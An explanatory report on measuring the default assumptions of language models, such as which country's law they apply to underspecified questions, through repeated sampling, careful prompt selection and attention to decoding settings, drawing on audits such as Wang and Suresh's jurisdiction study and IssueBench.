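# Inferring a language model's systematic assumptions from repeated samples across many prompts

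## What it means to say that a model assumes something

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users' questions often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Suppose a user types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" without naming a country. Germany, China and the United States run different schemes, so no single answer is right for everybody. The assistant could ask where the user lives or compare a few countries. Sometimes it instead describes the American rules without saying that they are American.

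The prompt comes from *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), which audited seven models to see which country's rules they supply when the user names none. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of assumption in answers to queries from real users, where a default US-centric perspective was among the four most frequent failures of the three models tested. Models also make assumptions about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), researchers prompted models to state these assumptions, for instance that the user was seeking emotional support and reassurance rather than objective information.

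In this report, an assumption is content that an answer relies on but that the prompt neither states nor implies. The term describes the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. A prompt is underspecified if its proper answer depends on a fact it does not give. One answer about American benefits to such a prompt shows only that the model can produce that answer. Claiming that the model assumes American law requires several answers to each of many different prompts, and a way to work out what the answers have in common.

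Research on tacit assumptions predates chat assistants. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) gave fill-in-the-blank sentences to the word-prediction models BERT and RoBERTa. The larger RoBERTa ranked "bear" first once the sentence listed fur, claws, teeth and a home in the woods. They were studying the properties that most people associate with a bear, whereas the unemployment case concerns a fact that the user left out about themselves.

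### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, list the common ways of picking a token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws one at random, using the model's probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most probable tokens more strongly, and zero is equivalent to greedy sampling.

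A token drawn early can determine the rest of the answer. If the answer happens to begin with "In the United States", American rules will follow, but the software could have drawn "In most countries" from the same probabilities and given the user a generic answer. The user sees only one draw from a range of possible answers.

The prompt also contains more than the user typed. The service's operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a chat as a written dialogue in which the request fills the user's turn and the model completes the assistant's turn. A base model, the version before the later stages of training (post-training), can do this only in a rudimentary way because it was trained to continue text of every sort. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026),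 post-training then elicits and refines one character, the assistant, from among the many that the base model has learned to simulate. A finding about the assistant may therefore not hold for the base model, or for the same assistant after a system prompt has told it to play someone else.

Repeated sampling works because answering a question does not change the model, and nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless someone copies the old text into the new prompt. Each new conversation with the same prompt starts with the same probabilities, and only the random numbers differ. The answers are therefore independent given the prompt and the settings. If the first answer described American law, the second is no more or less likely to do so. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that human subjects cannot be sampled this way, since people cannot completely forget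 their previous thoughts. Answers are also no longer independent when they come from the same conversation, or from an assistant with a memory feature that carries notes from old chats into new ones.

### The quantities to estimate

Take a particular assumption A, say "United States law applies". For a prompt x, let p(x) be the probability that the answer takes A for granted. Very different texts can do that. One answer might name the US Department of Labor, another might quote the weekly benefit in Ohio, and p(x) adds up the probabilities of them all:

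p(x) = Σ Pr(s | x), summed over every answer s that takes A for granted.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) defined a quantity of this form for moral choices in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Nobody can list every possible answer, so they sampled answers at temperature 1, mapped each one to the action it favoured, and used the share of answers favouring each action as the estimate. In the notation used here, if k of M sampled answers take A for granted, the estimate of p(x) is k/M.

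A statement like "this model assumes American law" reaches beyond one prompt. It concerns a prompt population P, the full set of prompts about which the conclusion is meant to hold. Let θ be the average of p(x) over that population:

θ = E[p(x)], with x drawn from P.

The estimate is the mean of the k/M values over the prompts in the sample. This uses the statistical framework that Miller (2024) set out for tests of model skill in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen super-population, gives each question its own mean score, and estimates the overall mean. If an answer scores 1 when it takes A for granted and 0 when it doesn't, the mean score for prompt x is p(x) and the overall mean is θ.

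The analyst has to choose how to weight the prompts in the average, and different choices can lead to different inferences. Scherrer and colleagues gave equal weight to several wordings of each scenario, and conceded that no natural distribution over wordings was available. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also weights wordings equally. The problem is bigger for topics. If half of all users ask about tax, a θ computed with equal weights over a list of legal topics is not the rate that users encounter.

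*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses an explicit assumption, exchangeability, to determine which prompts can be averaged together. Variants of a prompt must all measure the same construct, with the task, inserted content, answer format and scoring unchanged.

Both p(x) and θ depend on the model version, the system prompt and the settings, so a full notation would be p(x; m, c, h), where m is the version, c is the system prompt and h is settings such as temperature. Changing the system prompt alone can change the result substantially. On Wang and Suresh's English prompts, the US-developed models gave answers within a US framework 29.2% of the time with no added system prompt and 69.6% when the system prompt required a single best answer.

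The correct average also depends on temperature, as an example from Miller shows. A model answers true-or-false questions in one token, and at temperature 1 the probability of the scored answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so the average is 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, and the average rises to 3/4.

### Three claims of rising strength

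"The model assumes American law" may mean that the model is likely to answer one prompt as if American law applied, that it tends to do so across a population of prompts, or that one underlying state explains answers of different kinds. People easily switch between these readings, but evidence for one does not establish the next.

A regularity on one prompt is the easiest to establish. It takes repeated draws in fresh conversations and a reliable way to tell which answers contain A. The definition of "default belief" in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) concerns this kind of regularity. The paper tests whether detectors that read a model's internal activity can spot falsehoods when the model is playing a role, such as a flat-earther. Labeling an answer a lie first requires establishing what the model maintains when it is not playing a role.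 The paper defines a default belief as a stance that the default helpful assistant utters consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks for this with five draws per question at temperature 1.

If all five draws give A, that is fair evidence that A is the majority answer, because it would happen about one time in twenty if p(x) were 0.55 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). It is poor evidence that p(x) is close to 1, because a prompt with p(x) = 0.8 would also give A five times out of five about a third of the time.

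The check also runs on one question at a time, so it supports only the claim about single prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong because they wanted cases where the model demonstrably knows the answer and contradicts it in role-play. The remaining questions are not a random sample from any population, so their pass rate would not estimate θ. They are also factual questions with known answers, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, so the model's stance answers what the user asked rather than filling a gap in the prompt. The procedure would work just as well on an underspecified prompt, though.

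Establishing a pattern across a population of prompts requires many prompts, sampled from a P written down beforehand, and separate results for each prompt. Extra draws from a single prompt can't establish it, however many there are. The total across prompts can be very misleading, as an example with three prompts and ten draws each shows. Each cell in the table counts the answers that take A for granted.

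| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between prompts | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 of 30 |
| Uniform tendency | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 of 30 |

Both rows give an estimated θ of two thirds. In the top row, the model always assumes A on two prompts and never on the third. In the bottom row, it assumes A about two thirds of the time on every prompt.

The difference shows up in where the variance lies. Miller uses the law of total variance to divide the variance of the scores into a part between questions and a part within them. Applied to these counts as they stand, the total is 0.222 in both rows. In the top row all of it lies between prompts. In the bottom row 0.002 lies between prompts and 0.220 within them. (The between-prompt share is the intraclass correlation, which governs how much independent evidence a set of answers contains.)

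Luck can't plausibly explain the top row, because a prompt with p(x) = 2/3 would yield ten answers without A only once in 59,049 attempts. The bottom row is what a shared probability of about two thirds would produce, and ten draws per prompt are far too few to tell 0.7 from 0.6.

The two rows also support different forecasts for a fourth prompt. Given the bottom row, a sensible guess is that about two thirds of the fourth prompt's answers will contain A. Given the top row, the sensible guess is that nearly all or nearly none will, and three prompts provide very little evidence about which.

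What the split means depends on how the prompts differ. If they cover unemployment insurance, income tax and freedom of religion, the split may be a real finding that the model supplies American law on some topics and not on others. If they are three wordings of one question, the split is a warning that the answer depends on the wording. Scherrer and colleagues single out confident answers that change with the form of the question as hard to interpret, because the model appears to encode a specific belief but any reading of that belief lacks robustness.

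An experimenter could have used the same 30 draws on 30 different prompts, one draw each. That would usually give a better estimate of θ, but it could not distinguish a population in which two thirds of the prompts always yield A from one in which every prompt yields A two thirds of the time, because both produce A in two thirds of single draws.

The hardest claim to support is that one underlying state explains answers of different kinds. A model might often supply American benefit rules, give 911 as the emergency number and put the month first in dates. These could be three unrelated habits learned from training text. If a single state caused all three, such as one that functions as "this user is American", their rates would rise and fall together. When a user's other details make the model less likely to apply American law, it should also become less likely to give 911 or put the month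 first. The answers have to come from separate conversations, because once an answer has named the US Department of Labor, the rest of it will tend to be American whether or not such a state exists.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test with this structure. They gave the model 16 different prompts about each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single latent variable, one unobserved number per case, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They object to the common practice of equating the response to any single prompt with the belief. They also ask whether the number would describe the state of the base model, of one running conversation, or of a persona.

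Predicting one kind of answer well does not show that the same state produces other kinds. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options described by four graded attributes. They drew three answers per prompt and modelled the number of choices for the first option as binomial, with a probability specific to the prompt. The fitted model matched 80.4% of choices on new prompts, which supports the population claim for choices. But the attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time, so the evidence that the same state also produces the stated reasons is much weaker. Whether any such pattern amounts to a belief is a separate question.

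## Choosing prompts that leave the assumption open

Wang and Suresh wrote the 60 prompts used for their figures on American law. A different 60 could have produced a different rate, and sampling more responses to the same prompts would not have revealed this. The scope of a result depends on how the prompts were chosen.

### Defining the population

An analyst should first write down which prompts the conclusion is meant to cover. "Questions about law" is too loose because it doesn't specify who is asking, in what language, or whether questions that name a country count. A study of assumed jurisdiction might instead cover first messages in English from members of the public about a rule or public service that differs between countries, with no country named or implied. Because of the last condition, the result applies to only some real questions. If one in five real questions about public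 rules leaves the country out, and the model gives American answers to 30% of those, the assumption affects about 6% of all questions about public rules.

The analyst then lists the topics in the population and decides how much each one counts. If topic h makes up a share W_h of the population, and p̄_h is the average rate over the prompts sampled from that topic, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ W_h · p̄_h, summed over the topics.

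Sampling within each topic ensures that rare topics appear, and weighting each topic by its share of all questions restores their proportions. Suppose half of all questions concern tax, a quarter concern labour law and a quarter concern religious freedom, and the model assumes American law at rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted estimate is 0.55, while equal weights would give 0.47. Without usage data the weights are guesses, so it is better to report the topic rates separately.

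Prompts rarely come from the population by lottery. Somebody writes them or a filter picks them out, and some kinds get in more easily than others. Let s(x) be the relative chance that prompt x ends up in the test. The average rate among the selected prompts then differs from θ by

bias = Cov(s(x), p(x)) / E[s(x)],

with the covariance and the mean taken over the population. The bias is zero if a prompt's chance of selection is unrelated to how often it triggers the assumption. Suppose half the prompts in the population are terse and half are long, and the model assumes American law in 60% of answers to the terse ones and 20% of answers to the long ones, so θ is 0.40. If long prompts are four times as likely to be selected, they will make up 80% of the test, and the average will be 0.28. Adding more prompts chosen the same way gives a more precise estimate of 0.28.

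Researchers often take whatever prompts are at hand. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. One of its examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam, whose examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review covered 445 benchmark articles, and only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

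### Why a hundred paraphrases are not a hundred questions

An analyst can reword "unemployment insurance and its coverage" a hundred times and get a hundred prompts, but they all concern unemployment insurance. To see what this costs, write the rate for wording j of question i as

p_ij = θ + a_i + b_ij,

where a_i is the question's departure from the overall average and b_ij is the wording's departure from its question. Call their variances σ_a² and σ_b². Leaving aside the noise from a limited number of draws, the squared error to expect when estimating θ is

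- σ_a² + σ_b²/100 for a hundred paraphrases of one randomly chosen question
- (σ_a² + σ_b²)/100 for a hundred randomly chosen questions in one wording each.

If the standard deviation is 0.3 between questions and 0.1 between wordings, the typical error is about 0.30 in the first design and 0.03 in the second. The paraphrases in the first design average out the effect of wording but not the effect of the question. The second design estimates θ at least as well as the first for any values of the two variances.

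The hundred paraphrases give a precise rate for unemployment insurance and show how much that rate depends on wording. A study with a fixed budget could instead ask many questions, each in a few wordings, to estimate how much the rate varies across questions and across wordings. Wang and Suresh used one wording per topic in each language.

### Four sources of prompts

| Source | Who or what selects the prompts | Usual selection bias |
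|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | The researcher | Tidy phrasing, and only topics the researcher thought of |
| Generated by a model | The model, its instructions and any source documents | Longer and more evenly spread than real queries; may carry the generator's own assumptions |
| Taken from user logs | The people who used that service, then the researcher's filters | Reflects one service's users and whatever survives filtering |
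| Nearly empty | The researcher, who removes almost all content | Matches no group of users; small phrases suggest a genre |

Generated prompts are easy to produce, and 47.5% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used synthetic examples to increase their size. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared synthetic queries with real ones in a deployed assistant that searches a collection of documents before answering. Real queries averaged 7 words, while synthetic ones averaged 10 to 20 words and used richer vocabulary. Judging by the synthetic queries, over 90% of searches needed extra help from a language model, but only 27.8% of the real ones did.

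Synthetic questions can differ from real ones in topic as well as length. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), the synthetic questions were spread across a whole document collection, while real users mostly asked about a few things, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Returning the same five popular pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

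Both studies measured document search, so they don't show how generated prompts affect the assumptions in an answer. But short prompts usually leave more unsaid. If models assume more when that happens, a set of long generated prompts will give an estimate of θ that is too low.

A model that writes prompts can also include the fact they were meant to leave out. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) traces where the concepts in model-written queries come from, including concepts from the answer that a searcher would not yet know. A model asked for questions about unemployment benefits might write about "filing a claim with the state". That phrase already suggests the United States, so using the prompt to test which country a model assumes would be circular.

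Anyone with a sample of real prompts can check generated prompts against it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this for simulated users by extracting features of behaviour beyond wording, clustering them, and comparing how real and simulated users are distributed across the clusters.

### The jurisdiction audit

Wang and Suresh wrote their prompts by hand, starting from a list of topics. To pick topics and check coverage, they reviewed legal datasets such as LegalBench, collections of common legal-help questions, and international documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They copied no questions from these sources. The topics include income tax, workplace safety, food inspection, and judicial independence.

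They then removed the cues from each prompt (country names, the names of statutes and agencies, and localised institutional terms) and reduced what was left to a short noun phrase. A bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions and checked that they meant the same thing.

The full list of prompts shows how hard it is to remove every cue about the country. "Labor protections" and "public transportation" follow American usage. "Value-added tax or consumption tax systems" suggests a country other than the United States, which has no national value-added tax. One Chinese prompt uses the term 行政复议 (administrative reconsideration), the name of an appeal procedure under a mainland Chinese statute. All the Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. None of these cues determines the country, but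 each could make some countries more likely than others. An easy check would be to show the prompts to people who don't know the study's purpose and ask which country each one is about.

Each of the seven models received every prompt in both languages under three conditions. The first had no added system prompt, the second ("helpful") asked for a direct and concise answer, and the third told the model to give only its single best answer. An annotator who could not see which model had written each answer recorded the country whose rules the answer mainly used, or marked the answer as generic or as comparing several countries. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

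| System prompt | Models developed in | Language | US | China | Other country | Several | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None added | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None added | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None added | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Helpful | US | English | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
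| Helpful | US | Chinese | 1.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
| Helpful | China | English | 18.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Helpful | China | Chinese | 1.7 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
| Single answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

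The language of the prompt is a better predictor of which country a model assumes than the developer's home country is. With the single-answer instruction, the China-developed models applied American rules to English prompts even more often than the US-developed models did.

#### The size of the language effect

Wang and Suresh summarise the effect of language with two differences. The China gap is the share of answers using Chinese rules when the prompt is in Chinese, minus the same share when it is in English. The US gap is the share using American rules in English, minus the share in Chinese:

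Δ_CN = p(China | Chinese) − p(China | English)

Δ_US = p(US | English) − p(US | Chinese)

They computed 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on artificial samples drawn from the data, in this case 5,000 of them. They resampled whole models and whole prompts because answers that share a model or a prompt are not independent. They also recalculated the gaps with each model removed in turn. In the table, the gaps are in percentage points, with the intervals in parentheses.

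| Models developed in | System prompt | China gap | Range with one model removed | US gap | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None added | 42.5 (17.1 to 65.0) | 33.3 to 54.4 | 28.3 (17.1 to 40.4) | 25.6 to 32.8 |
| US | Helpful | 44.6 (15.0 to 70.8) | 32.8 to 58.3 | 28.7 (10.8 to 47.5) | 20.6 to 36.1 |
| US | Single answer | 57.9 (20.4 to 84.6) | 48.9 to 76.7 | 69.6 (55.8 to 81.7) | 66.7 to 75.0 |
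| China | None added | 53.9 (42.2 to 66.1) | 50.0 to 57.5 | 15.0 (5.6 to 24.4) | 12.5 to 18.3 |
| China | Helpful | 44.4 (27.2 to 60.6) | 38.3 to 52.5 | 17.2 (8.3 to 27.2) | 15.0 to 20.8 |
| China | Single answer | 45.6 (18.9 to 75.0) | 30.0 to 59.2 | 75.6 (66.7 to 84.4) | 75.0 to 76.7 |

Every interval lies above zero, and both gaps have the expected sign in all seven models under all three system prompts. The direction of the gaps is well supported for these models and prompts, but their size is much less certain. The China gap could be anywhere from 15 points, which would be a modest tendency, to 71 points, which would be an overwhelming one.

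Much of that uncertainty comes from differences between models. Removing one topic domain at a time gives ranges at most 8 points wide, while removing one model at a time gives ranges up to 29 points wide. This comparison is a little unfair because dropping one model of three or four discards more data than dropping one domain. Still, across the three system prompts, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25.0% of its English answers and Gemini-3-Flash in 53.9%. With so few models in each group, the average for "US-developed models" depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

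#### What the denominator does

With no added system prompt, the US-developed models gave 240 answers in English. The reported percentages correspond to 70 answers using American rules, one using Chinese rules, two using another country's, and 167 that committed to no single country. Dividing 70 by all 240 answers gives 29.2%. Dividing it by the 73 answers that committed to one country gives 95.9%. The two figures are linked by the rate of commitment:

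29.2% = 30.4% × 95.9%.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Someone in Canada who wants to know how often these models will describe American rules without being asked needs the 29.2%, which also matches the definition of θ as an average over all answers. The 95.9% is how often the models choose the United States when they do settle on a country. Quoting it alone would hide that most answers didn't settle on one.

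The 95.9% also does not apply to the answers that committed to no country. The single-answer instruction gives an idea of what happens when the models have to choose a country on those prompts. Committed answers rise from 73 to 220, and those using American rules rise from 70 to 167. Of the 147 additional committed answers, 97 (66%) use American rules, and nearly all the rest use the rules of some third country. The American share of committed answers therefore falls to 75.9%, while the American share of all answers more than doubles. The prompts on which the models committed without this instruction seem to have been those where American rules were the most likely choice anyway.

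The share moves in the opposite direction for the China-developed models, with American rules accounting for 63.0% of their committed English answers with no added prompt and 89.6% with the single-answer instruction. No general correction converts one condition's figure into the other's.

With the instruction, the seven models together give American rules in 74.5% of English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese-language answers. The instruction nearly eliminates comparisons between countries, but about four in ten Chinese-language answers from the US-developed models remain generic, since a single answer need not name a country. The 74.5% measures what the models choose when they are forced to commit to one answer, so it should not be used as an estimate of what users see by default.

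#### Limits of the audit

Seven models, 60 prompts, two languages and three system prompts make 2,520 combinations, which equals the number of answers, so each combination was sampled once. The temperature was 0.1, so a prompt that would yield American rules in 40% of draws at temperature 1 could easily yield none here. The 29.2% is therefore closer to the share of prompt-and-model pairs whose most common answer is American than to the average probability of an American answer at a higher temperature. The data also can't show whether a given prompt would produce the same country every time.

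Several things besides language itself could explain the difference between the Chinese and English results. The prompts differ in wording and script, and companies that serve a model through an API may add hidden instructions, including ones tied to language or location. Wang and Suresh therefore claim only an association in deployed systems, not an effect of language alone.

They also state that the prompts are not a representative sample of real requests for help. A heading such as "Budget transparency and public reporting rules" resembles an encyclopaedia title and may invite a general survey. Somebody who has just lost a job would more likely ask how long their benefits last. That question also leaves the country open, but it calls for a specific answer, so the model could well apply American rules more often, though only a test on such questions would settle that.

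### Nearly empty prompts

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, reduced the prompt to a short opening, or seed. They wrote 36 seeds in six styles. Some were conversational ("Actually,"), some introduced reasoning ("Let's think step by step."), some began a research article ("This paper discusses"), and some were a single punctuation mark. They also dropped the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Sixteen models then continued randomly chosen seeds at temperature 1, producing 16,000 texts each and 256,000 in all.

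A language model labelled the topic of each text. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) together made up over half of the output from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion was the topic of 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

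The sample is effectively much smaller than 256,000 texts, because each model's 16,000 texts come from only 36 seeds, about 444 per seed. Suppose the share of mathematics varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we treat the seeds as a random sample of possible openings, using 36 of them would give a standard error of 1.7 points, about five times the 0.34 points from sampling 16,000 texts. Generating another million texts from the same seeds would reduce only the 0.34-point error.

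Kwon and Zou checked how much the choice of seeds mattered by splitting the seeds into halves ten times and comparing the resulting topic distributions. The average divergence was 0.064, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). But each half contained three seeds of every style, so this check could not detect an effect of style. When they compared styles directly, they found that mathematics and programming ranked at the top after conversational, step-by-step and punctuation-only seeds, while research-article seeds produced more medicine and biology.

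That is unsurprising, because "The findings demonstrate" suggests a scientific paper even though it names no topic. The overall percentages therefore depend on giving the six styles equal weight, and no group of users determines what the weights should be. Comparisons between model families are more reliable, because every model received seeds from the same list.

Removing the chat template changes the behaviour being studied. With the template, the models often responded to a seed by asking what the user wanted to think through. Kwon and Zou also had 14 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most of the metaphors were about a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Studying what a chat assistant assumes therefore requires keeping the template.

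All 16 models in *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) had been through post-training, and leaving out the chat template doesn't undo it. Together AI's summary of the paper therefore goes too far in describing the outputs as a glimpse of what a model has learned to generate before alignment and prompting take over. The outputs also contain traces of post-training, since when they got stuck in repetition, the repeated phrases included stock assistant phrases such as "let me know" in 27.8% of Qwen's cases and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's.

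The topics a model tends to write about don't show what it is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than any other family, in under 0.2% of texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse. Similarly, a model that writes about mathematics after the prompt "Actually," doesn't necessarily assume its users are mathematicians when they ask about something else.

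### Prompts built from real requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models take sides on political issues when a user asks for help with writing without requesting a stance. Its prompts are based on requests people had typed. A consistent stance in the responses counts as an assumption here because the prompt doesn't supply it.

IssueBench is built from 1.77 million opening messages in five sets of conversations. Keeping only the English messages that could be relevant left 408,100, and a GPT-4 classifier found that 32,100 of these concerned political issues. From clusters of similar messages, the researchers extracted 212 issues, such as AI regulation. Separately, four annotators took 8,700 requests for writing help and replaced the issue in each with a blank. They kept the original spelling, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". Combining 3,916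 unique templates with neutral, positive and negative versions of the 212 issues gave 2.49 million prompts.

The experiments used 1,000 of the templates with five draws per prompt at temperature 1, which gave 5,000 answers per model for each neutrally worded issue. A model had a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its answers fell in one category. All eight models tested had one on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its stance was for or against on 111 of those and neutral on the other 69. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

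This design handles topic and wording separately. Thousands of templates make the result for one issue robust to how people phrase the request. But a claim about political issues in general rests on 212 issues, even with millions of prompts. Claims about issues outside that list need more care. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on the 20 issues with matching survey data, and found the models closer to Democratic voters on all but three. They say it is unclear whether those 20 are representative of the issues in US politics.

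Prompts from real logs have their own selection bias. The conversations come largely from people who used free research chat sites or shared their ChatGPT conversations through a browser plugin. These users may ask for different things than people who pay for an assistant at work. The researchers also required at least 15 messages per cluster, which dropped 39% of the political messages and removed the rarer concerns. They excluded clusters of very toxic prompts as well.

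Recombining issues and templates changes the population of prompts again. Every issue is paired with every template equally often, although real users presumably ask for essays on some issues and rap lyrics on others. Removing duplicate templates also gives a common request the same weight as an odd one that appeared once. The pieces of each prompt are real, but the researchers determined how often each piece appears. To estimate the rate that users encounter, an analyst would have to keep the original frequencies.

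#### Finding out what a request leaves open

IssueBench works because the researchers decided in advance that the stance would be missing. For ordinary requests, someone has to work out which information is missing. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets. It marked 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and a query could have more than one label. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed further context.

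For those queries, the models wrote follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. After "Is coffee good for you?", for example, the follow-up might be whether the user has high blood pressure. Each follow-up question had to matter for the response, and each possible answer had to call for a different response. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. These requirements can also be used to test whether a prompt belongs in a study of assumptions. If every plausible answer to the follow-up leads to the same response, the prompt leaves nothing important open.

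Malaviya and colleagues then tested which users a model's default answers suit. GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 queries for each user attribute, such as age or income, without being told anything about the user. Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each answer's relevance to each kind of user from 1 to 5. The ratings were higher for people in Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

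The evidence for this is uneven. Human ratings on 25 queries per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, and the researchers call for stronger agreement before drawing firm conclusions. An answer can also suit a group without assuming that the user belongs to it. Advice to see a doctor suits people who can afford one, but it may not rest on any assumption about income. The method is good for finding candidate assumptions, which a study can then test by examining what the answers rely on.

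### Varying prompt, persona and model together

Opinion fuzzing is a proposed method that varies the prompt, a simulated persona and the model together, and studies the whole spread of answers. It suits someone who wants a forecast or a judgement and needs to know how much the result depends on arbitrary choices.

To show what a particular model assumes, a study has to separate the model's effect on the answers from the prompt's. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 10 prompts and drew 100 answers per prompt from each model. Because every model answered every prompt, they could separate the two effects, which would have been impossible if each model had received different prompts. Prompts explained 36.4% of the variance in originality, and the choice of model explained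 40.9%. For the number of ideas produced, prompts explained only 4.2% and the model 51.3%. These figures show that a prompt set varied enough for one outcome may be too narrow for another. Ten prompts are also a small basis for either.

Personas need particular care because they can supply the fact that the prompt was meant to leave open. If the model is told to answer as an accountant in Ohio, its use of American tax rules follows from the instructions. A persona such as "a cautious adviser" is safer but may still imply a nationality or profession, so it should go through the same cue check as the prompts.

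## Drawing repeated answers from the model

The share of sampled answers that take American law for granted, k/M, estimates p(x) for one exact combination of prompt, model version, system prompt and settings. If any of these changes without the analyst noticing, k/M no longer estimates p(x) for that combination.

### What the settings do to the estimate

Suppose the first token decides whether an answer will be American or generic, and the model gives the American option a probability of 0.7. A temperature T turns each token probability p_i into

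q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T), summed over all tokens j.

Many services also apply top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The table shows the percentage of American answers under various settings, for the 70/30 prompt and for one where the model's own split is 97/3.

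| Setting | 70/30 prompt | 97/3 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60 | 85 |
| Temperature 1 | 70 | 97 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 74 | 98.7 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 | 99.9 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99.98 | over 99.99 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 70 | 100 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 100 |

Greedy decoding gives 100% on the 70/30 prompt, however many draws the analyst takes, because the generic answers never appear despite their 30% probability. If the probabilities were reversed, it would give 0%. If p(x) were 0.7 on every prompt, θ would be 70%, but greedy decoding would give 100%.

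With longer answers, greedy decoding can even miss the kind of answer that makes up most samples. For example, a model might give three American openings probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and one generic opening a probability of 0.30. American answers would then make up 70% of draws at temperature 1, but greedy decoding would start with the generic opening every time.

Top-p truncation at 0.95 keeps both answers to the 70/30 prompt but removes the rare answer to the 97/3 prompt, which then never appears, however many samples are drawn. Analysts can apply truncation without choosing to, because software often has it on by default. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) report that the program they used to run models defaults to a temperature of 0.8, top-p of 0.95, a limit of 40 candidate tokens, and a penalty on repeated tokens.

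Sampling at temperature 1, without truncation or penalties, draws answers according to the model's own probabilities. An analyst who wants to know what a product's users see needs that product's settings instead. Either target is reasonable if the analyst states which one they estimated. When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, the analyst can read p(x) directly instead of sampling.

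### Repeated draws that are not really repeated

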